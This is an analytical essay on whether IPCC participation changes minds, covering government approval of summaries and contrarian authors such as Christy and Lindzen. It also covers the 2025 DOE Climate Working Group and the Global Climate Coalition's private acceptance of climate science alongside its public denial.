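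Still, the governments that prepare most thoroughly tend to be those whose scientists write the reports, and they probably have the least to learn from the sessions. Often the countries that could learn the most send one person or nobody.

### The ownership argument

Defenders of government approval often emphasize ownership more than learning. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit that governments had approved the fourth assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Two former Bureau members, Chris Field and Vicente Barros, have called shared ownership a key part of the reports' influence. The idea is that a government whose delegation has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it in later negotiations, whatever its ministers believe.

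Ownership in this sense is closer to a commitment than a belief, so it could work even if no delegate learned anything. It would be useful because negotiators could argue about what to do without reopening the science. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) write in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that the approved view usually goes unchallenged in UN climate talks.

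Approving a finding has not always kept a government's representatives from questioning it later. In 2007 governments, including Saudi Arabia's, approved a summary that found human activity very likely responsible for most recent warming. Two years later, Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator, Mohammad Al Sabban, suggested that leaked emails between climate scientists cast doubt on the human cause.

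In 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States asked the IPCC to record that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report. De Pryck explains that they feared others would use it to demand stronger action. Neither objection concerned a particular finding. Approval may have discouraged these governments from contesting the science point by point, but it did not make them accept the report as a basis for decisions.

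Governments usually don't dispute approved findings in UN talks, but even this is weak evidence that approval creates a sense of ownership, since they might accept a finding simply because the evidence for it is strong. A better test would compare findings in the approved summaries with equally well-supported findings that appear only in the chapters. If approval creates ownership, negotiators should dispute the chapter-only findings more often.

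### Three governments since 1990

Saudi Arabia is the clearest case of a government that changed what it argued about. From the first assessment onward, its delegates questioned the confidence authors assigned to findings and tried to stop the text from singling out carbon dioxide among the greenhouse gases. In Madrid in 1995, they objected to wording a contact group had settled in their absence. They withdrew one objection when Saudi Arabia faced being the only country named in a footnote, which looks like acquiescence.

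In 2007 Saudi Arabia and China proposed weakening the finding that human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, for example by deleting "very". By the sixth assessment, the Saudi delegation was concentrating on fossil fuels. In the Working Group III session of 2022, observers recorded seven attempts to add "unabated" to references to emissions. The word limits a sentence to uncaptured emissions, which allows for continued use of oil and gas. Hughes interprets the change as a government accepting that it has lost some arguments and moving on to others.

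The shift in Saudi arguments may not show learning, even though a delegation that argues about which emissions to cut seems to accept that emissions matter. The 2007 examples come from the sessions on physical science and impacts, while the 2022 examples come from the session on mitigation, where fossil fuels were bound to be a main subject. A fairer comparison would follow Saudi interventions within the same working group. Turnover may also explain part of the shift, because a younger team led by Malak Al Nory had replaced Al Sabban's.

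A leaked US diplomatic cable gives another reason for the new team. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference, the Saudi minister's office was unpleasantly surprised that other countries supported an accord Al Sabban had expected to fail. A senior official told American diplomats that Al Sabban would not keep his position for long and that Saudi Arabia needed a way to "climb down". The official's concern in this private conversation was a diplomatic miscalculation. The part of the cable that Hughes reproduces does not suggest that IPCC evidence had changed the ministry's view of the climate.

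The United States also stressed uncertainty in 1990, but its later course was less steady. Under Donald Trump, it issued a statement distancing itself from the 1.5°C report. Under Joe Biden, it was among the most active delegations when governments approved the sixth assessment's three main volumes in 2021 and 2022. Under Trump again, it stayed away from the 2025 session that agreed the seventh assessment's outlines. It had plenty of expertise throughout, and supplied more summary authors for the fifth and sixth assessments than any other country. If the US government as a whole had learned from the IPCC, its position should have survived a change of president. Individual officials, who do not set that position, may well have kept what they learned.

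Less is recorded about China. Accounts of the first two assessments mention few Chinese interventions, but in 2007 China joined the Saudi attempt to weaken the finding on human causes. Its written comments on the fifth assessment's mitigation summary dealt with responsibility for emissions, which countries can dispute while accepting the same physics. China complained that the draft highlighted the recent growth in emissions and neglected historical emissions per person, a measure that makes long-industrialised countries look worse.

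All three governments changed their arguments or the parts of the text they contested, but it is much harder to tell whether their officials changed their beliefs. One author recalled that delegates speak more openly about their motives in contact groups, but the published summaries of the sessions do not attribute what delegates say there.

The Paris experiment offers some evidence about private beliefs. It included 34 people from countries that the researchers classed as major fossil-fuel exporters, among them Russia, Qatar, Norway and the United States. They did not expect significantly less warming than other policymakers did, although representatives of vulnerable and emerging economies put more probability on warming above 4°C. The exporter group was small and varied, and it included nobody from Saudi Arabia. But if exporters' representatives already expected about as much warming as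 other policymakers, disbelief was probably not the main reason for their governments' objections, and more evidence would not have removed those objections.

### Whether legislators get the message

There are few delegates, and most countries need their legislators to pass climate policy. If a government's approval of a summary spreads knowledge at home, this should be especially likely in the United Kingdom. Its delegation was unusually experienced, British scientists made up about a tenth of recent summary authors, and its parliament was the first national parliament to declare a climate emergency.

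Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, used a poll of 100 members of parliament from September and October 2023. It asked when global emissions had to peak to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to a 2022 IPCC report. The MPs chose from six dates between 2025 and 2050. Only 14.9% picked 2025, the answer the researchers counted as correct. Random guessing would have produced a slightly higher share. Almost a third chose 2040 or later. A separate survey of 2,002 members of the British public produced nearly the same results.

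Labour MPs were also right more often (27%) than Conservatives (8.5%), whose party was in government and whose ministers had therefore been responsible for approving the text. The poll excluded ministers, the politicians most likely to have heard from the delegation, because they may not express views that depart from government policy.

This was a demanding test in some ways, since it covered a single finding and some of the 16% who chose 2050 may have confused the peak in emissions with Britain's net-zero target. The correct answer is also a simplification, because one of the report's lead authors told the BBC that emissions had to peak *before* 2025. Kenny and Geese caution that MPs may know other findings better, and that knowing a finding does not mean believing it. They also cite a 2010 survey of Peruvian legislators, who knew little about ten statements based on the fourth assessment,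 so the problem may not be limited to one date.

The survey cannot show how much difference approval made, because it has no results from before the report or from a country that had not approved it. But about a year and a half after the British government approved a widely reported finding, most of the MPs polled could not identify it. An assessment body that wants legislators to know its conclusions probably has to brief them directly.

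## Including dissenting scientists: what happened to contrarians who took part

IPCC lead authors spend about three years on a text and have to answer every reviewer, while government delegates argue over it for a week or two. If working alongside opponents changes minds, it should have changed the minds of the contrarians who wrote for the panel, meaning scientists who dispute its main findings on human-caused warming or the seriousness of that warming. Two prominent contrarians, John Christy and Richard Lindzen, were lead authors on the Working Group I volume of the third assessment, published in 2001.

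### Christy and the satellite record

Christy, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, builds temperature records. In 1990 he and Roy Spencer, then at NASA, published a global record made from weather satellite measurements. For much of the 1990s it showed little or no warming in the lower atmosphere. Thermometers on the ground showed clear warming, and climate models projected that the air above would warm at least as fast. Contrarians heavily emphasized the gap. The IPCC assigned Christy to write about upper-air temperatures in chapter 2, which covered observed changes in climate.

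Much of the gap came from errors in the satellite record, and Christy accepted the corrections. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the Californian company Remote Sensing Systems, showed that the satellites slowly lose height, which creates a false cooling. In 2005 Wentz and Carl Mears found a mistake in how Christy and Spencer had allowed for gradual changes in the time of day each satellite passes overhead. Christy and Spencer publicly agreed and raised their estimate of warming from about 0.09°C to 0.12°C per decade. Mears and Wentz's figure was about 0.19°C. If that figure counts as the evidence, this revision represents a weight of about a third on the measure introduced earlier. But that figure may also have been wrong, and Christy had technical reasons for keeping his other choices.

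A year later a US government report, which Christy and Mears both helped write, found that the discrepancy in the global average had disappeared, although one remained in the tropics. This is the clearest case of a contrarian revising a specific estimate, but the IPCC deserves little credit for it. A rival group redid the analysis and described the errors in journals, where the people who had made them could check the arithmetic.

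Christy kept his wider conclusion. In *Testimony of John R. Christy* (2015), written for a Senate subcommittee, he argued that models showed the middle of the atmosphere warming three times as fast as it actually had, and four times as fast in the tropics. His argument no longer required a record without warming, only one with less warming than models had predicted. He was partly right. The IPCC's sixth assessment found, with medium confidence, that most models had overestimated recent warming high in the tropical atmosphere.

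### Should authors judge their own critics?

Christy also objects to how the IPCC works. In *Examining the Process concerning Climate Change Assessments*, Christy (2011) told a House committee that lead authors have the last word on passages that weigh their own research against that of their critics.

Christy's main example comes from his own chapter. Its section on the past thousand years featured the "hockey stick", a graph that shows a long, slight cooling followed by a steep rise in the 20th century. Michael Mann, the section's lead author, had made the graph and had received his PhD only months before the IPCC selected him. Christy wanted the section to include temperatures from a borehole in the Greenland ice, which suggested a medieval period warmer than today. He raised this at each authors' meeting, but Mann did not have to act on it, and the section left the study out. The authors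 had also seen a tree-ring curve by Keith Briffa that fell after 1960 while measured temperatures rose, but the published version stopped at around 1960. The decline mattered because if tree rings missed modern warming, they might have missed medieval warming too.

Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist, also reviewed the fourth assessment. He had published evidence that industrialisation was distorting temperature records on land. According to Christy, the authors, some of whom maintained those records, added a passage after the review had closed that described the finding but dismissed it with a claim about natural air circulation, for which they gave no evidence. McKitrick later tested the claim and reported that it was false. Some climate scientists dispute his original finding. Even if they are right, adding a rebuttal when reviewers can no longer answer it is the practice Christy objects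 to.

Christy's letter to the National Academy of Sciences in May 2001, which he reproduced in his testimony, is milder. He accepted "as much blame as anyone" for the chapter's treatment of the past thousand years. He had not noticed that the Greenland study was missing until the week before, when he read the finished report in detail. He explained that the authors had called the 1990s only "likely" the warmest decade of the millennium because they were unsure, and he told the academy that the process had generally been pleasant. Someone later leaked emails from the University of East Anglia in which several IPCC authors discussed how to present the graph. By 2011 Christy was describing the lead authors as "gatekeepers" who protected a preferred view. His opinion of the process seems to have worsened mostly after he left it.

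Muir Russell's 2010 inquiry into the emails answered the complaint most directly. It found that the university's scientists had worked in large author teams that were jointly responsible for the text, and could not decide the wording on their own. Christy counters that such inquiries did not cross-examine witnesses or hear properly from the critics. Joint responsibility is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since by Christy's own account he and the rest of his team let Mann's section through.

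On the science, Christy was partly right. He served on a National Research Council panel that reviewed the evidence in 2006. The panel criticised Mann's statistics and choice of tree rings, and found that such studies had understated their uncertainty. It also found that the statistical flaw had made little difference to the result, and that the late 20th century was plausibly the warmest period in a thousand years. The main text of Christy's 2011 testimony includes the criticisms but not that conclusion.

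His complaint also applies to his own role, because he co-created the satellite record and the IPCC had asked him to assess upper-air temperatures, just as it asked the creator of the hockey stick to assess the past millennium. Barring everyone with a stake would remove many of the people who understand the data best. A better remedy is to have someone else check how authors deal with criticism, and the third assessment was the first to use review editors for this. Review editors can press authors to answer a comment, but the authors still decide what the text says.

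### Lindzen and the chapter on feedbacks

Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a lead author of chapter 7, on the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming. He had argued since about 1990 that climate models exaggerate this amplification. Warm air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, so most scientists expect water vapour to add substantially to the warming from carbon dioxide. Lindzen thought the atmosphere would largely offset this added warming.

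The chapter concluded that the balance of evidence favoured an amplification about as large as in the models. As it neared publication, Lindzen and colleagues at NASA proposed the "iris effect", in which high cirrus clouds shrink as the surface warms and let more heat escape. Lindzen thus signed the chapter while publishing an argument against its conclusion. That need not be dishonest, since lead authors sign a review of the literature, not a statement of belief. But it means that the author list is poor evidence of what each author thinks.

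Lindzen had few complaints about the chapters. In Senate testimony in May 2001, he objected mainly to the summary for policymakers and said that coordinators had pressed authors to tone down criticism of models. A National Research Council committee that included Lindzen looked into the charge the same year. It called the full report admirable and agreed that the summary put less emphasis on the reasons for uncertainty. But the report's American authors told the committee that nobody had changed the summary without the consent of the scientists in charge, and that most changes had mattered little.

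The committee also found that the IPCC's conclusion on human-caused warming reflected current scientific thinking. Within days Lindzen wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the press had misread the committee's report and that there was no consensus on what caused long-term climate trends. He accepted that the world had warmed, that carbon dioxide had risen and that more of it was likely to cause warming. Five years later he made nearly the same points in the same newspaper, in an article that a reader pasted into RealClimate's *Open Thread on Lindzen Op-Ed in WSJ* (2006). He still denied that these points established human responsibility for past warming or gave cause for alarm.

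The replies on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, were scathing. Lindzen had argued that storms outside the tropics should weaken as the poles warm faster than the equator. One of the scientists conceded that idealised simulations show weaker winds, but pointed out that the storms would carry more water and could do more damage.

In 2009 Lindzen and Yong-Sang Choi used satellite data to argue for very little warming. Other scientists found serious flaws in their paper, and in 2011 the two published a revised analysis with much the same conclusion. The following year Lindzen told the *New York Times* that the first paper contained "stupid mistakes" and was embarrassing. Like Christy, he publicly admitted a technical error but kept the view it had supported.

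### Landsea and Tol

Two other scientists fell out with the IPCC but were not contrarians in the same sense. Chris Landsea, a hurricane researcher at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, accepted that greenhouse gases were warming the planet and had agreed to contribute material on Atlantic hurricanes to the fourth assessment. In October 2004 Kevin Trenberth, the coordinating lead author who had invited him, took part in a press conference that linked warming to the season's destructive hurricanes. Landsea believed no published research supported this link and complained to the IPCC's leaders, who replied that Trenberth had spoken as an individual. Landsea resigned in January 2005 with an open letter.

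His later work suggests he would have been worth keeping. In 2010 he and Kerry Emanuel, who had argued that warming was already making hurricanes stronger, published a review in *Nature Geoscience* with eight other specialists. Despite their earlier disagreements, they all accepted that nobody could yet tell whether past changes in hurricane activity went beyond natural variation, and that future storms would probably be stronger on average but not more frequent. The review covered one narrow subject, and no government took part in writing it. The IPCC had judged in 2007 that people had "more likely than not" contributed to more intense hurricanes, and in 2013 it lowered this to "low confidence".

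Richard Tol, a Dutch economist, withdrew from the team drafting the summary of the fifth assessment's Working Group II report before the approval session in March 2014, saying that the draft had moved from manageable risks towards alarm. He stayed on as a coordinating lead author of the report's chapter on economic sectors. The chapter relied heavily on his own compilation of studies of economic damage, which contained errors, and the IPCC later corrected the text. Tol, one of the panel's sharper critics, had therefore been a lead author assessing his own work, which is the practice Christy complains about.

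Dissenting authors who resign warn outside readers of a problem but lose their influence over the text. Tol gave the warning and kept his influence over the chapter. An assessment body could make that easier by letting authors decline to sign a particular summary without resigning.

### How little a few cases can show

Working Group I had about 120 lead authors for the third assessment, so Christy and Lindzen were fewer than 2% of them. Neither served as a lead author again. Christy suspects that he lost later appointments because he spoke out, and that governments stopped nominating scientists with known alternative views. This is hard to test without a record of what unsuccessful nominees believed. *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, which describes the process from the inside, reports that those who select authors rely partly on publication and citation counts. The leaked emails reinforced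 a perception that a few long-standing members were keeping critical work out, and drew attention to the need for newcomers when the IPCC picked authors for the fifth assessment.

The two men were also unusually unlikely to change their minds, because each had built much of his reputation on a particular argument by the time he joined. A mildly sceptical author who was persuaded in 1999 would have had no reason to tell Congress, so the public record probably leaves out the quieter successes. It also leaves out quiet failures, such as sceptics who kept their doubts to themselves. Two well-documented cases can show that taking part does not reliably change a committed opponent's main conclusions, but they provide very little evidence of how it affects anyone else.

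### Why evidence moved them little

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen did fieldwork among American climate scientists starting in the mid-1990s. Her 2008 article *Experiences of Modernity in the Greenhouse* examines three physicists who helped lead the opposition to climate policy: Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg. All three had held some of the most senior posts in American science and had since founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank. Seitz also led the public attack on a chapter of the second assessment.

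Lahsen does not think money explains their views. They had made their careers after the Second World War, when physicists had great prestige and easy access to government, and most Americans expected technology to bring progress. By the 1990s environmental scientists had taken over some of that influence, and many warned of the harm technology does. The three physicists saw the climate assessments as part of that loss. They regarded environmentalism as irrational and considered themselves better judges of evidence than the younger specialists who ran climate models.

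In a later article on climate scepticism, Lahsen also describes research meteorologists who trained in theory and observation and distrusted the growing dominance of computer models. This description fits Christy and Lindzen better than the story of the three physicists, who never wrote for the IPCC. Christy calls climate science "murky" and insists that model output is a hypothesis, not proof. For someone with that view, ten more model studies that agree with each other add very little. But he can accept that his own satellite record contains an error, because he trusts the kind of evidence that reveals it.

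Lahsen's explanation fits the advocacy coalition framework, in which people defend their core beliefs by filtering the facts. But this kind of fieldwork cannot show how much of a person's resistance comes from identity and how much from reasonable scientific judgement. Mainstream scientists also have identities and careers to protect.

### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

The UN Secretary-General and the chair of the IPCC asked for an outside review in March 2010, after the leaked emails and the Himalayan glacier error. In its review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), the InterAcademy Council found that a chapter did not always cite alternative views if its lead authors disagreed with them. This supports part of Christy's complaint. But the council also thought that reasonable views "need not be given equal weight or even described fully". In *External review affirms quality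 of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes*, the Pembina Institute pointed out that both statements are on the same page and predicted that the IPCC's opponents would use only the first.

The InterAcademy Council recommended that lead authors explicitly document that they had considered a range of scientific views. Coordinating lead authors and review editors were to confirm that properly documented alternative views had received due consideration. The council also said review editors should use their full authority to ensure that the report reflects genuine controversies. These recommendations still leave authors to decide how much weight a minority view deserves, so printing the minority's own estimate would be a stronger remedy.

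The IPCC secretariat suggested that co-chairs could reinforce the existing rules on differing views and that the panel might also amend them. In October 2010 the panel mostly chose to reinforce them. It reaffirmed that covering the full range of views was a core principle and urged authors and review editors to follow the rules rigorously.

The panel did more about conflicts of interest, adopting its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011) the following May. The current version (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. It accepts that authors will be biased in this sense and calls for a balance of perspectives when they are chosen. That is sensible, but an author who reviews a dispute over their own data has a personal stake as well as a viewpoint, and a balanced team may still defer to that author. Judith Curry, a climate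 scientist who had become a prominent critic of the panel, argued in her 2014 post *IPCC TAR and the hockey stick* that its recent policies did nothing about the problems Christy had raised and that its selection of authors was too opaque.

### Other ways to bring opponents together

After the IPCC's troubles in 2010, the Dutch parliament asked its government to involve climate sceptics more in research. One result was Climate Dialogue, a website that the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute and the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency launched in 2012 with Marcel Crok, a journalist critical of the IPCC. Its editors invited a few scientists with different views to write opening essays on a narrow subject and then question each other in public, with a moderator. Christy debated Mears and the Australian climate scientist Steven Sherwood on warming in the tropical atmosphere. The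 editors then listed where the participants agreed and disagreed.

That aim is modest but useful. The participants did not have to produce a common text, so nobody had a reason to give in out of fatigue, and readers could see which facts the dispute depended on. The site ran for only about two years, covered a handful of subjects, and does not seem to have measured anyone's views before and after.

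The American Physical Society tried something similar for one day in January 2014, while reviewing its statement on climate change, which had called the evidence for warming "incontrovertible". It invited three mainstream scientists (William Collins, Isaac Held and Benjamin Santer) and three critics (Christy, Curry and Lindzen). A small group of physicists questioned them, and the society published the transcript. The invited experts do not seem to have changed their views.

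The chairman, Steven Koonin, was a physicist who had been BP's chief scientist and a senior energy official under Barack Obama. He later wrote that the workshop had left him shaken by how immature climate science was. He resigned from the review, and in September 2014 argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the science was not settled. Under the advocacy coalition framework, new information should sway brokers more easily than the rivals themselves, and here it moved a broker away from the mainstream. The society did not follow him, and its new statement, adopted in 2015, called human influence on recent warming increasingly dominant, though it dropped the word "incontrovertible". Giving each side three seats may have made the field look more evenly divided than it was, a risk in any debate with equal teams.

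The best example of a critic who changed his mind is Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley. Muller had criticised the hockey stick and doubted the quality of the surface temperature records. In 2010 he started Berkeley Earth to rebuild those records, partly with money from a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch. The team used data from more than 39,000 weather stations, far more than earlier groups. It tested each of the critics' main objections, which concerned badly placed stations, the growth of cities, selective use of data and adjustments to the readings. In 2011 it found that land was warming by very close to the amount earlier groups had reported. In July 2012 Muller announced in the *New York Times* that human activity was almost entirely the cause of the warming.

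Muller told his own side that it was wrong about a fact, which is especially strong public evidence. He had chosen the tests himself, so he could not easily blame a rival's method for the result. But Muller was easier to persuade than Christy or Lindzen. He had no temperature record of his own to defend, and he said in 2011 that he had never been a sceptic except in the scientific sense.

His result persuaded few others. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had campaigned against the station data, had promised to accept whatever the project found. He rejected the findings when they came out, objecting to the period they covered and to their release before peer review. Curry had worked on the project but declined to be a co-author of the later paper on causes. Muller seems to have been convinced by doing the analysis himself, which had less effect on people who only read it.

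### The Climate Working Group

Christy suggested in his 2015 testimony that 5–10% of the money for the IPCC and climate research should pay for a "red team", a group of qualified scientists who would write up the hypotheses they thought the panel had ignored. He got something close to it in March 2025, when the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, assembled a Climate Working Group of Christy, Curry, Koonin, McKitrick and Spencer. They began work in April and had until 28 May to deliver a draft. Their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), came out in July.

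Christy and colleagues accept that emissions are raising carbon dioxide concentrations and that this has a warming influence. They argue that models predict too much warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that warming may do less economic damage than people commonly believe. They say they chose subjects that recent assessments had downplayed or left out. All five were known critics of mainstream assessments, although Wright described them as a diverse team. The group included nobody from the other camp whom they could have learned from.

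Climate scientists soon responded to the DOE Climate Working Group's report. Carbon Brief asked scientists, including some the report had cited, to check the report's claims, and 56 replied. Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp then edited a point-by-point review by more than 85 scientists, which was 450 pages long according to *Climate Experts’ Review U.S. DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Kaplan, 2025). *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) concluded that the group had failed to represent the growing evidence of danger. Two weeks later, the National Academies confirmed that human emissions are the main cause of the long-term warming, according to RealClimate's *Lil’ NAS Express* (2025).

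Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that the scientists' review looked like the discussion he had hoped to start. Curry (2025) responded in more detail in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, written the day the review appeared. She called the review a laudable effort and the work of people "behaving like scientists". In reply to earlier comments, she had already drafted changes that deleted several sentences on the sun's influence and added a paragraph on shifts in where and when tornadoes occur and a subsection on what makes hurricanes costly. But she had only skimmed most of the review when she wrote that she would not change any of the report's conclusions. Christy and Lindzen had also corrected details and kept their conclusions.

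Two environmental groups had meanwhile sued. In January 2026 a federal court declared that the working group had been subject to the law on federal advisory committees, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. That law requires open meetings and a balance of viewpoints. According to the judge, as quoted in an email under the name of Lisa Friedman, the Energy Department did not deny that it had failed to provide either. McKitrick (2026) says in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* that the court's conditions stopped the authors from replying as a group or publishing a revision. He also defends the process as more open than the IPCC's, because the public could see the comments before the authors had answered them. He has a fair point about timing, but making comments public does not ensure that authors take them seriously.

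In *The Fix is Still In*, Dessler (November 2026) wrote that one of the authors had told him about a revised report that responds to the criticism. The group does not appear to have published it. Dessler expects the revision to be a sham, and calls the original report fossil-fuel propaganda by people with no interest in engaging with other scientists. Curry had written that her group was trying to get the science right and that its opponents insisted they already had. Each side attributes the other's position to its motives, much as the "devil shift" predicts.

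Yet Dessler's main demand is close to one Christy made in 2011. Dessler argues that authors naturally dismiss harsh reviews, so a neutral editor must decide whether the authors have answered the criticisms. He cites the IPCC's review editors as an example. Christy proposed that physicists, engineers and lawyers with no history of activism should oversee any new climate assessment, because authors should not judge their own critics. The Climate Working Group agreed to write its report only on condition of complete editorial independence, which left its five authors to decide whether they had answered their critics.

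## Including industry experts: private acceptance and public denial

Christy and Lindzen could publish whatever they believed, but a company scientist has less freedom because the employer decides what to do with the scientist's conclusions. The scientist can go to IPCC meetings, accept the evidence and report it accurately to colleagues, while the company keeps paying for advertisements that dispute it. Internal papers from the oil, coal and car industries show how far the industries' public claims diverged in the 1990s from what their scientists reported internally.

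### How companies take part

Companies can take part in the IPCC in three ways. Their employees can volunteer as expert reviewers, their trade associations can attend sessions as observer organisations, and governments or observer organisations can nominate company employees as authors.

Observers could do more in 1990 than they can now. Hughes describes their role then as loosely defined, and chairs let them suggest wording while governments approved the summary of the first assessment. The draft said that stabilising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would require emission cuts of 60–80%. Brian Flannery, an Exxon scientist representing the oil industry association IPIECA, wanted this clarified because of uncertainties about how carbon behaves in the climate system. Jeremy Leggett, who was there for Greenpeace, later described the exchange in a book quoted by the climate news outlet Drilled.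 Leading climatologists from Britain, Germany and the United States replied that the uncertainties did not remove the need for deep cuts. Nobody agreed with Flannery, and the panel ignored his advice.

When governments met in 1995 to approve the second assessment's summary on physical science, the working group's co-chair asked observers to let the government delegates speak. The change made the session more orderly but may not have reduced industry's influence. Flannery had to argue in the open, where scientists could answer him, and he could not block the text. If a lobbyist persuades a government delegation to raise the same point, the objection counts under the consensus rule.

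### The coalition's science committee

The Global Climate Coalition was the largest American lobby group against limits on emissions. The National Association of Manufacturers started it in June 1989, two years after governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut ozone-damaging chemicals. Industries that emitted greenhouse gases feared they would be regulated next, according to The Intercept (2022). *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) counts 16 founding organisations and a peak of 79 members in 1991. Oil and gas organisations made up only about 15% of members on average, while electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail sectors made up 45%. In its first testimony to Congress, the coalition argued that the evidence of harm was inconclusive. It also asked for industry scientists to take part in climate research.

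The Global Climate Coalition's Science and Technology Assessment Committee followed the IPCC closely. The Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019) draws on papers that the centre, a strong critic of the coalition, gathered from lawsuits, tax filings and private archives. The papers include an "IPCC tracker" budget, which made up about 30% of the coalition's committee spending from 1994 to 1996. It paid for company scientists to attend IPCC meetings and write up the findings, and came to only about $78,000 in 1996.

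The committee's co-chairs were Leonard Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, and Porter Womeldorff of the utility Illinois Power. In December 1995, just after governments had approved the second assessment's summary on physical science, Bernstein drafted a primer on climate change for the coalition. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* gives the main passages. Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions on the climate, were "well established and cannot be denied". Bernstein then reviewed the contrarian theories one by one, and found Patrick Michaels's questions about the temperature record unconvincing as arguments against greenhouse warming and Lindzen's evidence still weak. In Bernstein's view, the theories raised interesting questions but gave no convincing reason to reject the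 conventional model.

Bernstein's draft did not fully agree with the IPCC. It also listed the remaining uncertainties, and its statement about what nobody could deny concerned the *potential* effect of emissions. The IPCC had just gone further, concluding that people were probably already affecting the climate. Brulle describes the draft as accepting human-driven climate change as an established fact, which is more than that statement supports.

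The committee discussed the primer in January 1996 at the Washington offices of the Southern Company, a utility. People from Mobil, the American Petroleum Institute, Duke Power and the coal group Western Fuels attended. According to the minutes, also held by Climate Files, members removed the section on contrarian theories. The version they approved called claims of a significant human effect so far "unsubstantiated". The coalition never published Bernstein's version.

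Meanwhile the coalition was promoting the scientists whom Bernstein had found unconvincing. In its bulletin for December 1995, the month of the draft, it cited both Michaels and Lindzen and told readers that "no credible scientific evidence" showed human activity had caused the changes in climate (Climate Files' *1995 GCC Year-End Climate Watch Bulletin Vol. 3 Issue 5*). A background note in the committee's papers for April 1996 cited the two men again. Bernstein sent out the minutes, which record a plan to write up topics that were "sources of the uncertainty" in climate science (Climate Files' *1996 Global Climate Coalition Science and Technology April Minutes and Membership*). He was still co-chair in January 1997, when the committee planned to join an IPCC workshop.

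### The attack on chapter 8

The coalition's argument that climate science was too uncertain to act on became harder to defend after the second assessment. The summary for policymakers reported a "discernible human influence on global climate", although most of the surrounding paragraph was about uncertainty. The finding rested on chapter 8 of the Working Group I volume. Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist, was the chapter's convening lead author.

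Delegates accepted the chapter in Madrid in November 1995. Santer revised it in early December, and the full panel accepted the whole volume in Rome later that month. In spring 1996 the coalition accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing" in a memo to journalists about the revisions. The trade paper *Energy Daily* reported the charge in May. On 12 June Frederick Seitz, one of the three physicists in Lahsen's study, repeated it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Seitz quoted sentences that had expressed doubt about human influence and were missing from the published chapter. He had neither attended the meetings nor contacted Santer or anyone else at the IPCC before publishing.

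The critics claimed that changing a chapter after governments had accepted it broke the IPCC's rules, and that Santer had removed the doubts for political reasons.

Santer replied in a letter, also signed by about 40 other IPCC scientists and officials, that the rules required authors to respond to comments, including those made in Madrid. The US government had said in its review that it was "essential" for the authors to modify the chapter after the discussion there. Santer had also cut a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. John Houghton, a co-chair of the working group, had authorised the changes. None of the 96 countries represented in Madrid supported the complaint.

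Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, side with Santer but concede part of the first claim. The rules at the time neither allowed nor prohibited changes to an accepted chapter, because they did not specify when a chapter became final. So the critics were wrong that Santer had broken a rule, and Santer's side overstated its case by saying the rules required the changes. Schneider had signed Santer's letter, which makes the concession more credible.

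The claim about motives was much weaker. The previous July, Santer had presented the evidence in Asheville, North Carolina, to about six dozen climate scientists, including Christy. The session lasted hours and led the authors to change some wording, but they kept the main conclusions. An editorial in *Nature* called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but added that the later revisions might have subtly favoured arguments that agreed with the report's conclusions. That is a fair criticism of some of the wording, but it is not evidence of fraud.

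The IPCC's present rule that authors must list any changes to an accepted chapter would have left the coalition little to expose.

The science committee took part in the attack by giving the State Department a paper that questioned Santer's integrity. Around the same time, it advised the coalition in an internal document to quote IPCC chapters, which had gone through "rigorous peer review", and avoid the summaries, which governments had negotiated. The coalition was therefore relying on the chapters' peer review while telling journalists that the IPCC had corrupted it. The committee's members had followed the IPCC process closely, which had probably made them better at finding its weak points.

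The attack did not persuade governments. In July 1996 the United States announced that it would support a binding target for emissions, and its representative quoted the second assessment at length. According to Brulle, one IPCC official called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective". But Santer spent most of the summer answering the charges and had little time for research. An assessment body that invites its critics to take part should expect some of them to single out individual authors, and should have someone other than those authors ready to reply.

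### What company scientists already knew

Bernstein's draft shows that an industry expert who followed the IPCC accepted much of its science. It does not prove that the IPCC taught industry something, because there is no earlier statement of Bernstein's views to compare it with, and scientists at some oil companies had reached similar conclusions before the IPCC existed.

Exxon is the best-documented example. *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015) reports that the company's scientists had been warning executives about carbon dioxide since the late 1970s. In 1980 one of them, Henry Shaw, told a US government commission that it was "timely to consider ways of reducing CO2 emissions now". In a 1985 report for the Department of Energy, Flannery and Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, projected up to 6°C of warming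 by the end of the 21st century if emissions continued unchecked. Flannery was therefore already familiar with the evidence when he stressed the uncertainties at the IPCC in 1990.

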